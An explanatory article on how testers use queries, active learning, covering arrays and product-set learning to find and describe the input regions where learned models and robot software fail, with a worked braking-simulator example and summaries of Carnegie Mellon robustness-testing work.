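# Finding and describing the input regions where a learned model fails

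## What a description of a failure region is and how queries can produce one

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. It can do well on average and still fail on some recognisable kind of input, and the people who deploy it want to know which kind. Often they can run it on any inputs they like, as many times as time and budget allow. They then need to turn the results into a short statement of when the model fails, one that a person can read and act on.

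Most of the tools come from two older fields. Software testers feed programs awkward inputs to see what breaks, and machine-learning researchers study how a learner should choose its own examples. *Learning product set models of fault triggers in high-dimensional software interfaces* (Vernaza, Guttendorf et al., 2015) combines the two in a method for debugging robot software. That software was mostly hand-written code, a difference that matters when applying the method to a learned model.

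### Fields, queries and failure regions

In an invented example, a company tests a car's braking model in a simulator. The simulator builds each scene from 64 numbers between 0 and 100, such as fog density, sun height, vehicle speed and road wetness. The model then controls the brakes, and it fails if the car hits something instead of stopping in time. The tester doesn't know that the model fails exactly when fog density is at least 60 and sun height is at most 20, whatever the other 62 numbers are.

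Each of the 64 numbers is a field (machine-learning papers usually call it a feature), and an input is one complete setting of all 64. The failure test is the rule for deciding whether a run fails, which here means the car hits something. Software testers call this rule an oracle. A query is one run of the model on a chosen input, and its answer is "fails" or "passes". *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) defines queries mathematically. A teacher holds an unknown function f, the learner gives the teacher a point d, and the teacher returns f(d). An honest teacher never returns a wrong answer, so for now the same input always gets the same, correct answer.

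The failure region is the set of all inputs on which the model fails. For the braking model, this set is too large to list. Counting only whole-number values, the simulator can build 101^64 different scenes, a number with 129 digits, and the model fails on about 8% of them.

What a tester can collect is a list of some failing inputs, say twenty scenes that ended in a collision. The list is useful as evidence, but the next scene the car meets will almost certainly not be on it. A description such as "fog at least 60 and sun at most 20" is a different sort of thing, because it makes a claim about scenes nobody has run. It implies that a scene with fog at 73 and sun at 11 will fail. Ollando, Shin and Briand (2024), in *Learning Failure-Inducing Models for Testing Software-Defined Networks*, make the practical case for wanting this: to fix a failure, engineers need to understand the conditions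 under which it occurs. (Their systems are coded network controllers.)

A description that generalizes beyond the evidence can be wrong by having low precision or low recall. Precision is the share of the described inputs that fail, and recall is the share of failing inputs that the description covers. For the braking model, "fog at least 90 and sun at most 5" has perfect precision but poor recall, while "any fog" has high recall but poor precision.

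The two relevant fields are fog and sun height. A field is relevant if changing its value changes whether the model fails in at least some scenes. Fog makes a difference only when the sun is low. With the sun at 50, the tester can move the fog from 0 to 100 and the car will stop every time. A tester who varied one field at a time from an ordinary sunny scene would therefore wrongly conclude that none of the 64 fields mattered.

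### Passive and active learning

Suppose the company has a few thousand logged simulator runs. An analyst could train a classifier on them to predict collisions, then extract rules from it. This is passive learning, because the inputs were set by chance or by someone with other purposes. In active learning, the learner chooses each input, usually based on the answers so far.

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) compares random and selected training points using 400 points on a plane, drawn from two partly overlapping groups. A simple classifier trained on 30 random points labeled 70% of the remaining points correctly. When it instead selected 30 points close to its current estimate of the boundary, it got 90% right. Most of the random points lay well inside one group or the other, where their labels were easy to predict. On a real task, distinguishing posts about baseball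 from posts about hockey, the gap after 30 labels was smaller, with 81% accuracy for selected posts and 73% for random ones.

In both of those examples the learner picked from a pool of existing items. A tester with a simulator can also compose an input from scratch, which the literature calls a membership query. Membership queries have a mixed record when people supply the answers. Settles recounts an experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learner composed images of handwritten characters and asked humans to label them, and many of the images were unreadable hybrids. Settles also describes a laboratory robot that composed its own yeast experiments and cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with choosing experiments at random. The braking simulator is much more like the yeast laboratory, because running the test gives the answer even when a person couldn't. Dasgupta, in *Analysis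 of a greedy active learning strategy*, warns that composed inputs don't come from the distribution of real cases, so what the learner finds out may have limited value there. For example, the tester might find a collision in a scene that would never occur on a real road.

Dasgupta also works through the simplest case in which choosing the points to label reduces the number of labels needed. The inputs are points on a line that pass below some unknown threshold and fail at or above it. With randomly chosen labelled points, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε of them to get its error rate below ε. If it can instead sort m unlabelled points and choose which to label, it can locate the threshold among them by repeated halving, using about log m labels.

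The braking model has such a threshold in its fog field. Suppose the tester has one failing scene, with fog at 80 and sun at 10, and knows that the same scene passes with fog at 0. The tester changes only the fog, trying 40 (passes), 60 (fails), and then 50, 55, 57, 58 and 59 (all pass). These seven queries put the threshold at 60. Random scenes would need about 500 runs to place it within about one unit, because only 8% of the runs fail and their fog values are spread from 60 to 100. That is true even if the tester knew in advance that only fog and sun mattered.

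The gap widens quickly as failures get rarer. If the model failed only when three further fields also sat in the top tenth of their ranges, the failing share would drop from 8% to 0.008%, or one scene in 12,500. A dataset of 10,000 random scenes would then contain less than one failure on average, so a passive learner would have almost nothing to generalise from. An active learner may need many queries to find its first failure, but it can then query near that failure and collect as many more as it needs. Vernaza and colleagues claim this as a main advantage of their method over other learning-based ones.

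For learned models, the evidence for choosing queries is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. In *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation*, Lu and Ester (2019) trained a five-layer neural network to predict income from census records, then searched for readable if-then rules that would reproduce one of its two answers. Without new queries, the rules reached a recall of 0.602. When the search could create new records and query the network on them, recall rose to 0.688 with almost no change in precision, and the number of rules fell from 29 to 24, though the average rule grew longer.

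When Lu and Ester gave the passive version the same number of extra records up front, its recall was 0.678. Most of the gain from active learning therefore seems to have come from having more answers, and only about a hundredth from choosing the questions along the way. The result comes from one dataset in a workshop paper, and the rules describe what the network predicts, not where it goes wrong. A made-up census record has no true income to check the prediction against.

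### Why a description needs an assumption about shape

Halving worked on the fog field because the tester assumed that failures begin at one value and continue from there. Without some assumption of this kind, no feasible number of queries would support any description of the failure region. After a thousand runs of the braking model, practically all possible scenes remain untested, and it is logically possible that all of them fail or that none do. In Bshouty's formal set-up, the assumption is that the unknown function comes from a class of functions the learner knows beforehand.

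How much choice helps depends heavily on that class. Dasgupta gives an example of a very simple class, in which a straight line separates failing points from passing ones among m points on a circle. The line may cut off a single point or none, and a learner can't tell these cases apart without labelling all m points. For a separation picked uniformly at random, though, the expected number of labels is again only about log m. For other classes, even the average is high. If the learner knows only that exactly d of the m points fail, where d is at least 2 and at most half of m, any strategy needs at least m/8 labels on average. A model whose failures are isolated and have nothing in common is in this position, and those failures have no short description anyway.

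The Carnegie Mellon method assumes that the failure region is a product set, meaning that each field has a list of allowed values and an input is in the region exactly when every field's value is on its list. In symbols, the region is A₁ × A₂ × … × A₆₄, where Aᵢ is the list for field i. For the braking model, the fog list runs from 60 to 100 and the sun list from 0 to 20, while each of the other 62 lists contains every value. A list that contains every value imposes no condition, so the description can omit that field, leaving the two-part statement that a person can read. The description is also compact, since 41 fog values and 21 sun values represent 861 failing combinations of the two.

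This assumption is strong. If two failing inputs from a product set swap their fog values, both new inputs must also fail, and the same holds for any other field or group of fields. Many conceivable regions lack this property because their fields interact, such as one where the model fails whenever fog and speed add up to more than 120.

The assumption splits one infeasible problem into 64 small ones. *Modularity in Query-Based Concept Learning* (Caulfield and Seshia, 2019) studies this idea in theory, without testing any software or model. It shows that when membership in the whole depends only on membership in the parts, learning the whole can reduce to learning the parts. However, learning may still be difficult if the learner can't ask about the parts separately. A tester can't ask about fields separately, because the simulator runs only complete scenes and a "passes" result doesn't show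 which field was responsible. Starting the search from a known failing input, called a failing seed, solves this problem. If 63 fields keep the seed's values, which are already on their lists, the answer to the query depends only on the remaining field.

### From operating systems to robots

The approach goes back to Ballista, a Carnegie Mellon project for testing operating systems, which Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) describe in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*. For each data type, the team wrote a small dictionary of test values, some ordinary and some likely to cause errors. The integers included 0, 1, −1 and the largest integer the machine can represent. The tool then called each function with combinations of these values. The only requirement was that the software not crash or hang. With 190 values across 20 data types, Ballista tested 233 functions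 on ten operating systems and found robustness problems in between 42% and 63% of the functions.

One of those problems is itself a small product set. On several systems, the function that writes data to a file returned normally whenever the stated length was zero, but crashed when given a valid non-zero length and a null data pointer. Both arguments are relevant fields, and a dictionary of only bad values would have missed the crash, because the function doesn't crash on a null pointer when the length is zero.

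The same university, Carnegie Mellon, later extended the idea to robots in a project called ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures). Its test inputs include out-of-range sensor data and values that cause a division by zero, according to the Robotics Institute's *Stress Testing Autonomous Systems*. A single function call rarely puts a robot into an interesting state, so ASTAA alters chosen fields in the messages that pass between the parts of a running system. It counts violations of safety rules as failures, as well as crashes. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, reports on five years of this work with 17 systems. One robot compared its current speed with a limit. When the speed field held "not a number", the comparison always came out false, and the robot sped up indefinitely.

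A developer who gets only the log of a robot's failing run faces a long search, because the log contains many messages with many fields each. ASTAA used descriptions of the failure to help with this search. When a system allowed replay, ASTAA first reduced the log to a minimal set of messages that still produced the failure, then used the product set method to find the relevant fields and their failing values.

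Hutchison and colleagues found that one bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs they examined, although the bugs often had as many as 10 to 14 constrained fields. A single value can be enough because an ordinary message from a running robot already satisfies most of the conditions, and the tester has to supply only the last one. A full description of the failure region must still include the conditions that ordinary messages already satisfy.

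Vernaza and colleagues (2015) model the fault-triggering inputs as a product set, or Cartesian product. They report that the method is very efficient in the common case where few fields are relevant, and that it outperformed a basic decision tree, which is a modest baseline. They also used it to help debug a commercial autonomous ground vehicle.

All of this evidence concerns faults in code, and the shape assumption is plausible largely for that reason. In a later paper from the same group, *Active Learning Omnivariate Decision Trees for Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems*, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues say that faults in code tend to have the shapes of conditions that programmers write. A check that one field exceeds a constant puts a flat boundary at that constant, and a few such checks joined by "and" make a product set. A neural network's failures may happen to fall into a tidy region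 like the braking model's, but nobody wrote a condition that would make them do so.

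## Choosing the fields and the failure test, and finding a first failure

The braking example began with 64 named fields and a clear rule for failure, and the search for the fog threshold began from a known failing scene. On a real system, the tester has to choose the fields and the rule, and then find a first failure.

### Fields and their values

For the robots and the braking model, the fields were raw message values and simulator settings. Raw values work badly for images because an engineer learns nothing from a condition like "pixel 4,017 above 0.6". Testers instead use attributes that people can name. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, changed the rotation, darkness and saturation of photographs to test image classifiers. To test an image generator, they changed the profession and the place named in the prompt.

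The choice of fields limits what a description can express. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a learned robot-arm controller on scenes with 19 fields, including the positions of the camera and of the can the arm should pick up. They could report that failures clustered where the camera was to one side of its usual position and the can was far from the robot, to the left. They also tested a driving planner on recorded traffic scenes, each encoded as 384 numbers. The individual numbers have no names, so they don't directly give a similar description of the failures.

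A field can also be a property the tester computes from the input. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, by Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, gives an example from ordinary code, a find-and-replace function that overflowed when the search string and the replacement were both one character long. The number of possible string pairs is endless, but describing each pair by seven properties, such as length and the number of blanks, leaves only 2,592 combinations.

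The tester must also decide which values to try. The Carnegie Mellon dictionaries of exceptional values quickly expose checks that a programmer forgot to write, but a learned model's failures have no reason to occur at such values. Fog at 60 is an ordinary setting, and only a search across the range would find the failure there. A grid is a common compromise, though it can miss a failure region narrower than the gap between grid points. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, placed each object in their simulator at five positions along each axis, 60 to 80 pixels apart.

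### Deciding what counts as a failure

In hand-coded software, a crash is the easiest failure to detect, but testing only for crashes misses many bugs. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues also checked safety invariants, which are properties that must always hold, such as a speed limit. In one ground vehicle, 22 of the 27 bugs showed up only in these checks. Across all nine robot systems, the checks accounted for 38 of the 75 bugs. Learned models need such checks even more, because they usually return wrong outputs without crashing.

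An invariant suits a learned controller well because the tester doesn't need to know the correct action, only what must always hold, for example that the car must not hit anything. The tester still has to write the invariant correctly. Zizyte and colleagues found a drone that stayed within the speed limit along each axis while its overall speed exceeded it, so checking each axis separately would have missed the violation.

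For a classifier, the usual failure test compares the output with a known label. Sagar and colleagues generalize this by scoring both the model's output and the output a human wanted, and counting a failure when the scores differ by more than a chosen ε. The label must stay correct after the tester changes the input. This is true of a rotated photograph of a dog, which still shows a dog, but not of one darkened to solid black, which has no right answer. Where no label existed, as with generated images, Sagar and colleagues collected 1,000 human scores for quality and social bias.

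A third option is to compare the model with a reference system. Shi and colleagues tested world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment will respond to actions. They ran the real simulator from the same start and measured how far the model's prediction drifted from the simulator's result. For their main model, this required a second learned component, a converter that turns the model's internal state into positions, and the converter makes errors too. In one case, changing the start raised the position error from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels, while the converter's error on true states rose only from 1.13 to 1.66. The converter therefore seems unlikely to have caused the increase, although Shi and colleagues still attribute the main model's failures to the whole pipeline.

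When the test produces a number, the failure region depends on the threshold. Parashar and colleagues commanded a four-legged robot to move at set velocities and counted a tracking error above 0.7 as a failure. About 60% of the tests their method chose were failures by that standard, but only about 20% reached an error of 1.0.

That experiment also shows why the tester should look at what happened in a failing run. The robot moved inside a square of cardboard boxes, and in the failures it came close to a box and stopped because its obstacle avoidance switched on. Under the chosen failure test, this counted as failing to track the command, but an engineer might say that the robot did the right thing in a small arena.

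Finally, the tester needs a rule for which inputs are valid, because failures on invalid inputs can be uninformative about the model. Robustness testers deliberately send malformed values to test whether the software can handle a broken sensor. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, wanted starting positions that the environment would accept. In their task, an agent pushes a block to a goal. They removed any starting position in which the block was less than 80 pixels from the agent or the goal, which left 12,016 of 15,625 combinations. They also penalized runs in which little happened. A valid input may still be rare in use, as they point out, so the share of valid inputs on which the model fails is not its failure rate in deployment.

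### When the same input gives different answers

Unlike the cases so far, a real simulator can give different answers for the same input. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists the causes for a small rover with a neural-network controller, including rounding in the physics engine, the order of events and variation in the network's running time. Estimates of how many tests are flaky, meaning that repeated runs disagree, vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failing test. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study that found a third of the scenarios run in the driving simulator CARLA to be potentially flaky.

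With noisy answers, the failure region has to mean something like the set of inputs on which the model fails more than half the time. Suppose the braking model fails with probability 0.8 inside its region and 0.1 outside. A single run then gives the wrong answer 20% of the time inside and 10% outside. If the tester runs each input five times and takes the majority, an answer inside the region is wrong only when at most two of the five runs fail:

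0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ ≈ 5.8%

Outside, at least three of the five runs would have to fail, which happens 0.9% of the time.

Even occasional errors matter because a binary search discards half of the remaining values after every answer. The fog search began with a pass at 0 and a failure at 80, so its first query was at 40. If that run fails by bad luck, the tester looks only between 0 and 40, every later run correctly passes, and the search settles on a threshold of 40 instead of 60. The tester can't see the mistake because all the later answers are consistent with that threshold. The car would usually stop in time in a third of the scenes that the resulting description covers.

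With single runs, the chance that all seven fog queries come out right is only 43%. Running each query five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to 89% and takes 35 runs in total. Running each query seven times raises it to 95% and takes 49 runs. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a general guarantee that repeating each query ln(n/δ)/(½ − α)² times is enough, where n is the number of queries, δ is the tolerated chance of any wrong answer and α is the error rate of one run. The formula is cautious, since for the fog search, with α at 0.2 and δ at 0.05, it gives 55 repeats when seven are enough.

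Another approach uses fewer queries and never discards a value outright. The method in *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) gives every candidate threshold a weight and adjusts the weights after each answer. In the fog example, a failure at 40 is eight times as likely if the threshold is 40 or lower (0.8 against 0.1), so the weights of those candidates are multiplied by eight relative to the rest. A pass at 40 raises the relative weights of the higher thresholds by a factor of 4.5 (0.9 against 0.2), so two later passes there would outweigh an unlucky failure. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) credits Feige with an algorithm whose query count grows only as log n plus log 1/δ, where n is now the number of candidates. Repeating every query needs more queries in total, because the number of repeats per query grows with the length of the search.

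These calculations assume that runs are independent. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) warns that a test can also vary because an earlier run changed the state of the program, in which case five runs may all be wrong together. It recommends starting every run from the same state. Repeating runs also can't correct a fault in the simulator itself, so *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritizes results on which different simulators agree.

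### The cost of a first failure

If a fraction p of all inputs fail, the chance that n random tests include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The braking model fails on about 8% of scenes, so about 35 random scenes give a 95% chance of finding a failure. A failure region that restricts each of three fields to a tenth of its range fills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the space, so a 95% chance of hitting it takes 2,995 tests. A fourth such field raises the number to about 30,000. Irrelevant fields don't affect the number of tests needed, so it is the same whether the simulator has 64 fields or 6,400.

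Noise makes rare regions much harder to find. Suppose a tester runs 100,000 random tests across the whole space, where the region fills 0.001 of it and the failure probabilities are those used above. About 100 tests land inside the region, and 80 of them fail. Of the 99,900 outside, 9,990 fail. Fewer than 1% of the failures therefore come from the region, and a tester who used the first one as a failing seed would almost certainly start outside it. Testing each input five times and taking the majority result raises the share to only 10%, while testing each eleven times raises it to 77%. It makes sense to repeat the test only for inputs that failed the first time.

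### The Husky robot

Random tests are unlikely to find a thin region of ordinary-looking values. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues report such a case in hand-written software in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*. Their method, RIOT, tests one component of a robot on its own, which keeps each test fast. It then describes the inputs that make the component fail and searches for something in the outside world that could produce those inputs.

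The robot was the Husky, a Clearpath Robotics rover that plans and drives its own path. From a recorded run, the team kept the few thousand messages that went into a component called move_base and altered values in them until the component crashed. Delta debugging, which keeps removing messages as long as the failure persists, cut the log to a single map-update message. Part of the product set algorithm then identified two relevant fields in that message, x and y. By varying these, the team arrived at the rule that move_base crashed when x multiplied by y was negative or very large.

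The two fields interact in this rule, so the failing inputs don't form a product set. The pairs (−5, 5) and (5, −5) both crash the component, but swapping their y values gives (−5, −5) and (5, 5), which have positive products and don't crash it.

The team next disturbed the robot's external inputs and found that its velocity and goal point both affected x and y. An optimizer then varied these inputs to bring x and y closer to meeting the crash rule, and some legal goals crashed the robot. These goals lay in a strip along the bottom of the map, with horizontal coordinates between −100 and 100 and vertical coordinates between −100 and −80. Goals further out caused no crash, because the robot does not drive off the map.

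A dictionary of exceptional values would have missed the strip, since −90 is an ordinary coordinate. Katz and colleagues estimate that random testing would need about 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of hitting it, even if the tester already knew which inputs mattered. This implies that about one random test in 26,000 lands in the strip. The strip measures 200 by 20, so if only the goal's two coordinates varied, they must have come from a square about 10,000 units across, many times wider than the map. Drawing goals only from the map would have taken far fewer tests, so much of the difficulty depends on the range of values the tester chose.

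The crash also posed no danger to Husky owners, because the original software ignores the map-update message. The team modified the software to demonstrate the method.

### Covering arrays

If a failure depends on only a few fields, the tester can plan a set of tests that is certain to include the right combination. A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t fields appears at least once. Here is one for three fields with two values each and t = 2:

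| Test | Fog | Sun | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thin | high | dry |
| 2 | thin | low | wet |
| 3 | thick | high | wet |
| 4 | thick | low | dry |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values, so these four tests cover every pair of values that the full set of eight would. If the model fails in thick fog under a low sun, test 4 will show the failure.

The saving grows with the number of fields, because each test covers many combinations. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 possible settings and 960 three-way combinations. Thirteen tests cover all 960. For 34 switches, which have 17 billion possible settings, 33 tests cover every three-way combination and 85 cover every four-way one. For n fields with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every t-way combination grows as vᵗ log n.

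The case for small t comes from records of software faults. In recalled medical devices, one field was enough to trigger 65% of the faults, and one or two were enough for 96%. Kuhn and colleagues have seen no failure that needed more than six fields. They relate this pattern to the number of conditions that programmers put in a single "if" statement, but a neural network has no such statements.

On software for web browsers, 1,818 tests covering all four-way combinations found the same 72 failures as an earlier set of more than 36,000. The advantage over random testing can be much smaller. On a simulated computer network, 752 four-way tests found 14 configurations that locked up, while the same number of random tests found 10 to 13 on average. With 161 tests, the two approaches did about equally well.

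Covering arrays need many tests when fields have many values. To cover the region that limits three fields to a tenth of their range each, the tester would have to divide every field into ten bands. Any three fields then have 1,000 combinations of bands, so the array needs at least 1,000 tests, and more as the number of fields grows. With random testing, 2,995 tests already give a 95% chance of hitting the region.

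### Adaptive search in learned systems

Random tests and covering arrays don't use earlier results to choose later tests. With learned models, where failure is often a matter of degree, a near failure can suggest where to test next. Sagar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to guide the search in this way. Their agent chose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and saturation, and received a larger reward when the classifier was confidently wrong. It found 499 failures in the older classifier AlexNet, where random search found 33, and 109 in the stronger EfficientNet, where random search found 13. The agent chose some combinations much more often than others, so these counts overstate the variety of failures it found.

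Shi and colleagues built a search method called BASINLENS for their world models. Each input in the main experiment has six fields: the horizontal and vertical positions of the agent, block and goal. A query runs an input with eight random seeds and scores it by averaging the four largest prediction errors. After three random queries, the method fits a surrogate model, which takes little compute to run and predicts the scores of untested inputs and how uncertain each prediction is. The candidates for the next query are inputs anywhere on the grid that the surrogate rates as promising, and inputs that differ in one field from the worst failures so far. The method queries the best candidate and repeats the process.

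With 64 queries, 54.7% of BASINLENS runs found an input with a score of at least 1.60, compared with 40.6% for a standard search that used only the surrogate and 10.9% for random search. At its observed rate, random search would need roughly 440 queries to match BASINLENS. The lead of BASINLENS over the standard search is uncertain (p = 0.061), and with 32 queries the standard search was slightly ahead. BASINLENS had no advantage where one field dominated, and on Atari games either random search or the standard search did best.

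Shi and colleagues also tested the neighbours of these failures by moving one field at a time to the next value on the grid, using fresh seeds. The average score was 1.252 around the eight worst inputs and 0.546 around random inputs. A second set of seeds gave 0.997 and 0.648. This is the most useful result for describing a region, because it shows that at least some failures of a learned model extend over a neighbourhood. BASINLENS returns a list of inputs but doesn't describe the region they lie in.

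When tests on the real system are expensive, a cheaper proxy can guide the search. Parashar and colleagues pair, for example, a real robot with its simulation. They fit a surrogate to the few real results and correct its predictions near each candidate input x with the proxy's results:

μ(x) = mean(ŷ − βs) + β · mean(s′)

Here ŷ is the surrogate's prediction for a nearby input, s is the proxy's result for the same input, and s′ is the proxy's results for further nearby inputs. The weight β depends on how closely ŷ and s vary together, so a proxy unrelated to the predictions has no effect. The method also favours inputs unlike those already tested, so it doesn't use the whole budget on one kind of failure.

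With 170 tests, the driving planner failed on about 32% of the selected scenes, compared with 21% to 23% of random ones. The proxy contributed little because its correlation with the predictions was only about 0.15, and a version without it found slightly more failures (35%), though less varied ones. In detecting vehicles in real street images, with synthetic copies as the proxy, the correlation was about 0.5 and the proxy raised the share of failures from 17% to 24%. Removing both the preference for unfamiliar inputs and the spreading of tests within each batch raised that share to 32%, but lowered the measure of variety from 0.78 to 0.48. A tester who needs only one failing seed could accept the loss of variety, but one studying a model with several failure regions needs a seed from each.

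## Finding the relevant fields and their failing values

Product set learning, the method of Vernaza and colleagues, starts from one failing seed, finds which of its fields matter to the failure, and then tries other values in only those fields. Later papers from the group call it Hierarchical Product Set Learning (HPSL). The version here is a reconstruction from the group's published accounts, so the original may differ in detail. The proofs and query counts apply to the reconstruction.

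The failure region is again a product set, A₁ × A₂ × … × A_d for d fields, and field i is irrelevant if its list Aᵢ contains every value. Besides the failing seed, the method needs a passing reference, which can be any input that the model passes on. One is easy to find for the braking model, because 92% of random scenes pass.

### Finding the fields

Suppose the failing seed has fog (field 23) at 80 and sun height (field 41) at 10, and the passing reference has fog at 20 and sun height at 70. The other 62 fields also differ, so the tester has 64 differences that might explain why only the failing seed ends in a collision.

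The tester builds hybrids, which are scenes that take some values from the reference and the rest from the seed. Let hₖ be the hybrid whose first k fields come from the reference. Then h₀ is the seed, which fails, and h₆₄ is the reference, which passes. The result must change from "fails" to "passes" somewhere between them, and repeated halving finds such a place in six queries, because 2⁶ = 64. The tester learns that h₂₂ fails and h₂₃ passes. They differ only in their fog, so fog is relevant.

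To check whether fog alone explains the failure, the tester runs the reference with the seed's fog value. The reference still passes, so something else about the seed matters too. The tester keeps fog at 80 in every hybrid and repeats the halving, which identifies sun height. The reference fails when both fog and sun height have the seed's values, so the search stops.

| Query | Fields taken from the reference | Fog | Sun | Answer |
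|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | 20 | 10 | passes |
| 2 | 1–16 | 80 | 10 | fails |
| 3 | 1–24 | 20 | 10 | passes |
| 4 | 1–20 | 80 | 10 | fails |
| 5 | 1–22 | 80 | 10 | fails |
| 6 | 1–23 | 20 | 10 | passes |
| 7 | all except fog | 80 | 70 | passes |
| 8 | 1–32 except fog | 80 | 10 | fails |
| 9 | 1–48 except fog | 80 | 70 | passes |
| 10 | 1–40 except fog | 80 | 10 | fails |
| 11 | 1–44 except fog | 80 | 70 | passes |
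| 12 | 1–42 except fog | 80 | 70 | passes |
| 13 | 1–41 except fog | 80 | 70 | passes |
| 14 | all except fog and sun | 80 | 10 | fails |

Finding each of the two relevant fields takes six queries and one check, for a total of 14. Copying the reference's values into the seed one field at a time would also find both fields, but it would take 64 queries.

The halving never returns an irrelevant field, whatever the shape of the failure region, because a field is relevant by definition if two inputs that differ only in that field get different answers. Under the product set assumption, the search also returns exactly the "blocking" fields, those for which the reference's value is off the list. Since h₂₂ fails, all of its values are on their lists. The only new value in h₂₃, which passes, is fog at 20, so 20 can't be on the fog list. Each round of halving finds a blocking field in this way, and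 it can't find the same one twice, because a field already found keeps the seed's value in every later hybrid. When the reference finally fails, all of its remaining values must be on their lists, so no blocking field is left.

The proof also shows which queries to repeat when the simulator sometimes gives wrong answers. With the error rates used earlier (the model fails with probability 0.8 inside the region and 0.1 outside), the chance that all 14 single runs are right is only 11%. But the claim that fog is relevant depends only on h₂₂ and h₂₃. If an earlier wrong answer had sent the search to an irrelevant field, at least one of those two answers would also be wrong, and repeating both queries would expose it. The checks need repeating too, because a false "fails" there ends the search too soon. ASTAA, the Carnegie Mellon robot-testing system, removes some of this noise by replaying the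 log of the failing run. Hutchison and colleagues replay the log because it records every message that led to the failure, whereas the rule for altering messages can give different results on different runs.

Halving is also slow because each query must wait for the previous answer. A tester with three simulators can query h₁₆, h₃₂ and h₄₈ at once and cut the range to a quarter. This reduces the search from six rounds to three but increases the number of runs from six to nine. Katz and colleagues mention this trade-off for the tree-based searches in their tools.

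A more awkward problem is that a hybrid may not make sense. A robot's message might state a grid's size, height and width, and a hybrid could take the size from one message and the height from another. The software may reject such a message, which the tester sees as a pass, or crash because of the contradiction, which the tester sees as a failure, but neither result has anything to do with the original failure. One remedy is to always copy linked fields together. Hutchison and colleagues also found it more productive to leave timestamps, sequence numbers and version strings alone, because odd values there mostly made the system reject the message or stop at an early check, which hid more serious faults.

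### Finding the values

The tester now returns to the seed and changes one relevant field at a time. The other 63 fields keep the seed's values, so the answer depends only on the field that changes.

If the dictionary has 11 values, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, the tester has ten fog values left to try, because the seed already shows that fog at 80 fails. Likewise, ten sun values remain. Testing them all takes at most 20 queries, or 18 if the tester skips fog at 20 and sun at 70, which the field search has already ruled out. Trying every combination of fog and sun would take 121 queries. With a third relevant field, the counts would be 30 and 1,331.

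Based on the answers, the fog list is 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the sun list is 0, 10 and 20. Together they give 15 combinations that count as failing, but the tester has run only seven of them. The tester has not run a scene with fog at 100 and sun at 0, for example. That scene counts as failing only because of the product set assumption, and it might pass if the two fields interact.

Hutchison and colleagues later proposed a replacement for this part of the method, criticising value lists because they can't express a range. In their example, a field triggers the fault at 128 and above but not at 64 and below. An engineer would suspect a threshold between 64 and 128, but the list contains only tested values, so it doesn't show whether 100 triggers the fault.

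The tester can fix this by repeatedly halving the gap between a passing value and a failing one. The braking model passes with fog at 50 and fails at 60, and four more queries show that the threshold is exactly 60, as in the earlier fog search. Finding the sun's limit between 20 and 30 also takes at most four queries. The whole procedure uses at most 14 + 20 + 8 = 42 queries to find "fog at least 60 and sun at most 20".

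This repair assumes that if two neighbouring dictionary values cause failures, so does every value between them. That seems reasonable for fog, but a list works better for the faults the Carnegie Mellon group was looking for. "Not a number" doesn't lie between any two numbers, so no range can include it. The rules that Katz and colleagues describe can use either a set of values or bounds on a field.

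Hutchison and colleagues also criticize the last step for being exhaustive and therefore needing many queries. It tries every other dictionary value for every relevant field, so a fault with 14 relevant fields takes 140 queries if each field has 11 values, and 1,400 if each has 101. True-or-false fields need far fewer queries, since each has only one other value to try.

If the tester assumes that each list is one unbroken range, the dictionary is unnecessary. For fog, the model fails at 100, so the failing range has no upper limit, and halving the interval between 20 and 80 finds the lower limit in six more queries. The sun also takes seven queries, which reduces the total from 42 to 28. However, the tester would miss any separate group of failing values. If the model also failed with no fog, for instance because the scene had too much glare, the halving would miss that failure, but the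 dictionary's query at 0 would reveal it.

How well any of this works on a learned model is mostly unknown. In the closest evidence, Shi and colleagues tested around the worst inputs of their world model, but only one grid step in each direction. Those tests don't show where a field's failing values end or whether they form a single range.

### Fields that the reference hides

The search finds only the blocking fields, so it can miss a relevant field that isn't blocking. Suppose the reference had fog at 70 and sun at 70. It passes because the sun is high, although its fog is thick enough for a collision. The halving finds the sun field. The check then puts the seed's sun value into the reference, the car crashes, and the search stops after seven queries without identifying fog as relevant. The resulting description, "sun at most 20", covers every failing scene, but only 41 of the 101 fog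 values lead to a collision, so the description's precision is 41%.

The same thing happens when the seed and the reference have the same value in a relevant field, which is very likely in robot testing. In an example from Katz and colleagues, an extreme speed causes a safety violation only when a mode field has a certain ordinary value. Suppose a tester produces this failure by altering the speed in a recorded message. The unaltered message is the obvious choice of passing reference, but it has the same mode as the seed, so the search would report speed alone. Katz and colleagues say that HPSL reports both fields, so it must compare the seed with inputs that have a different mode.

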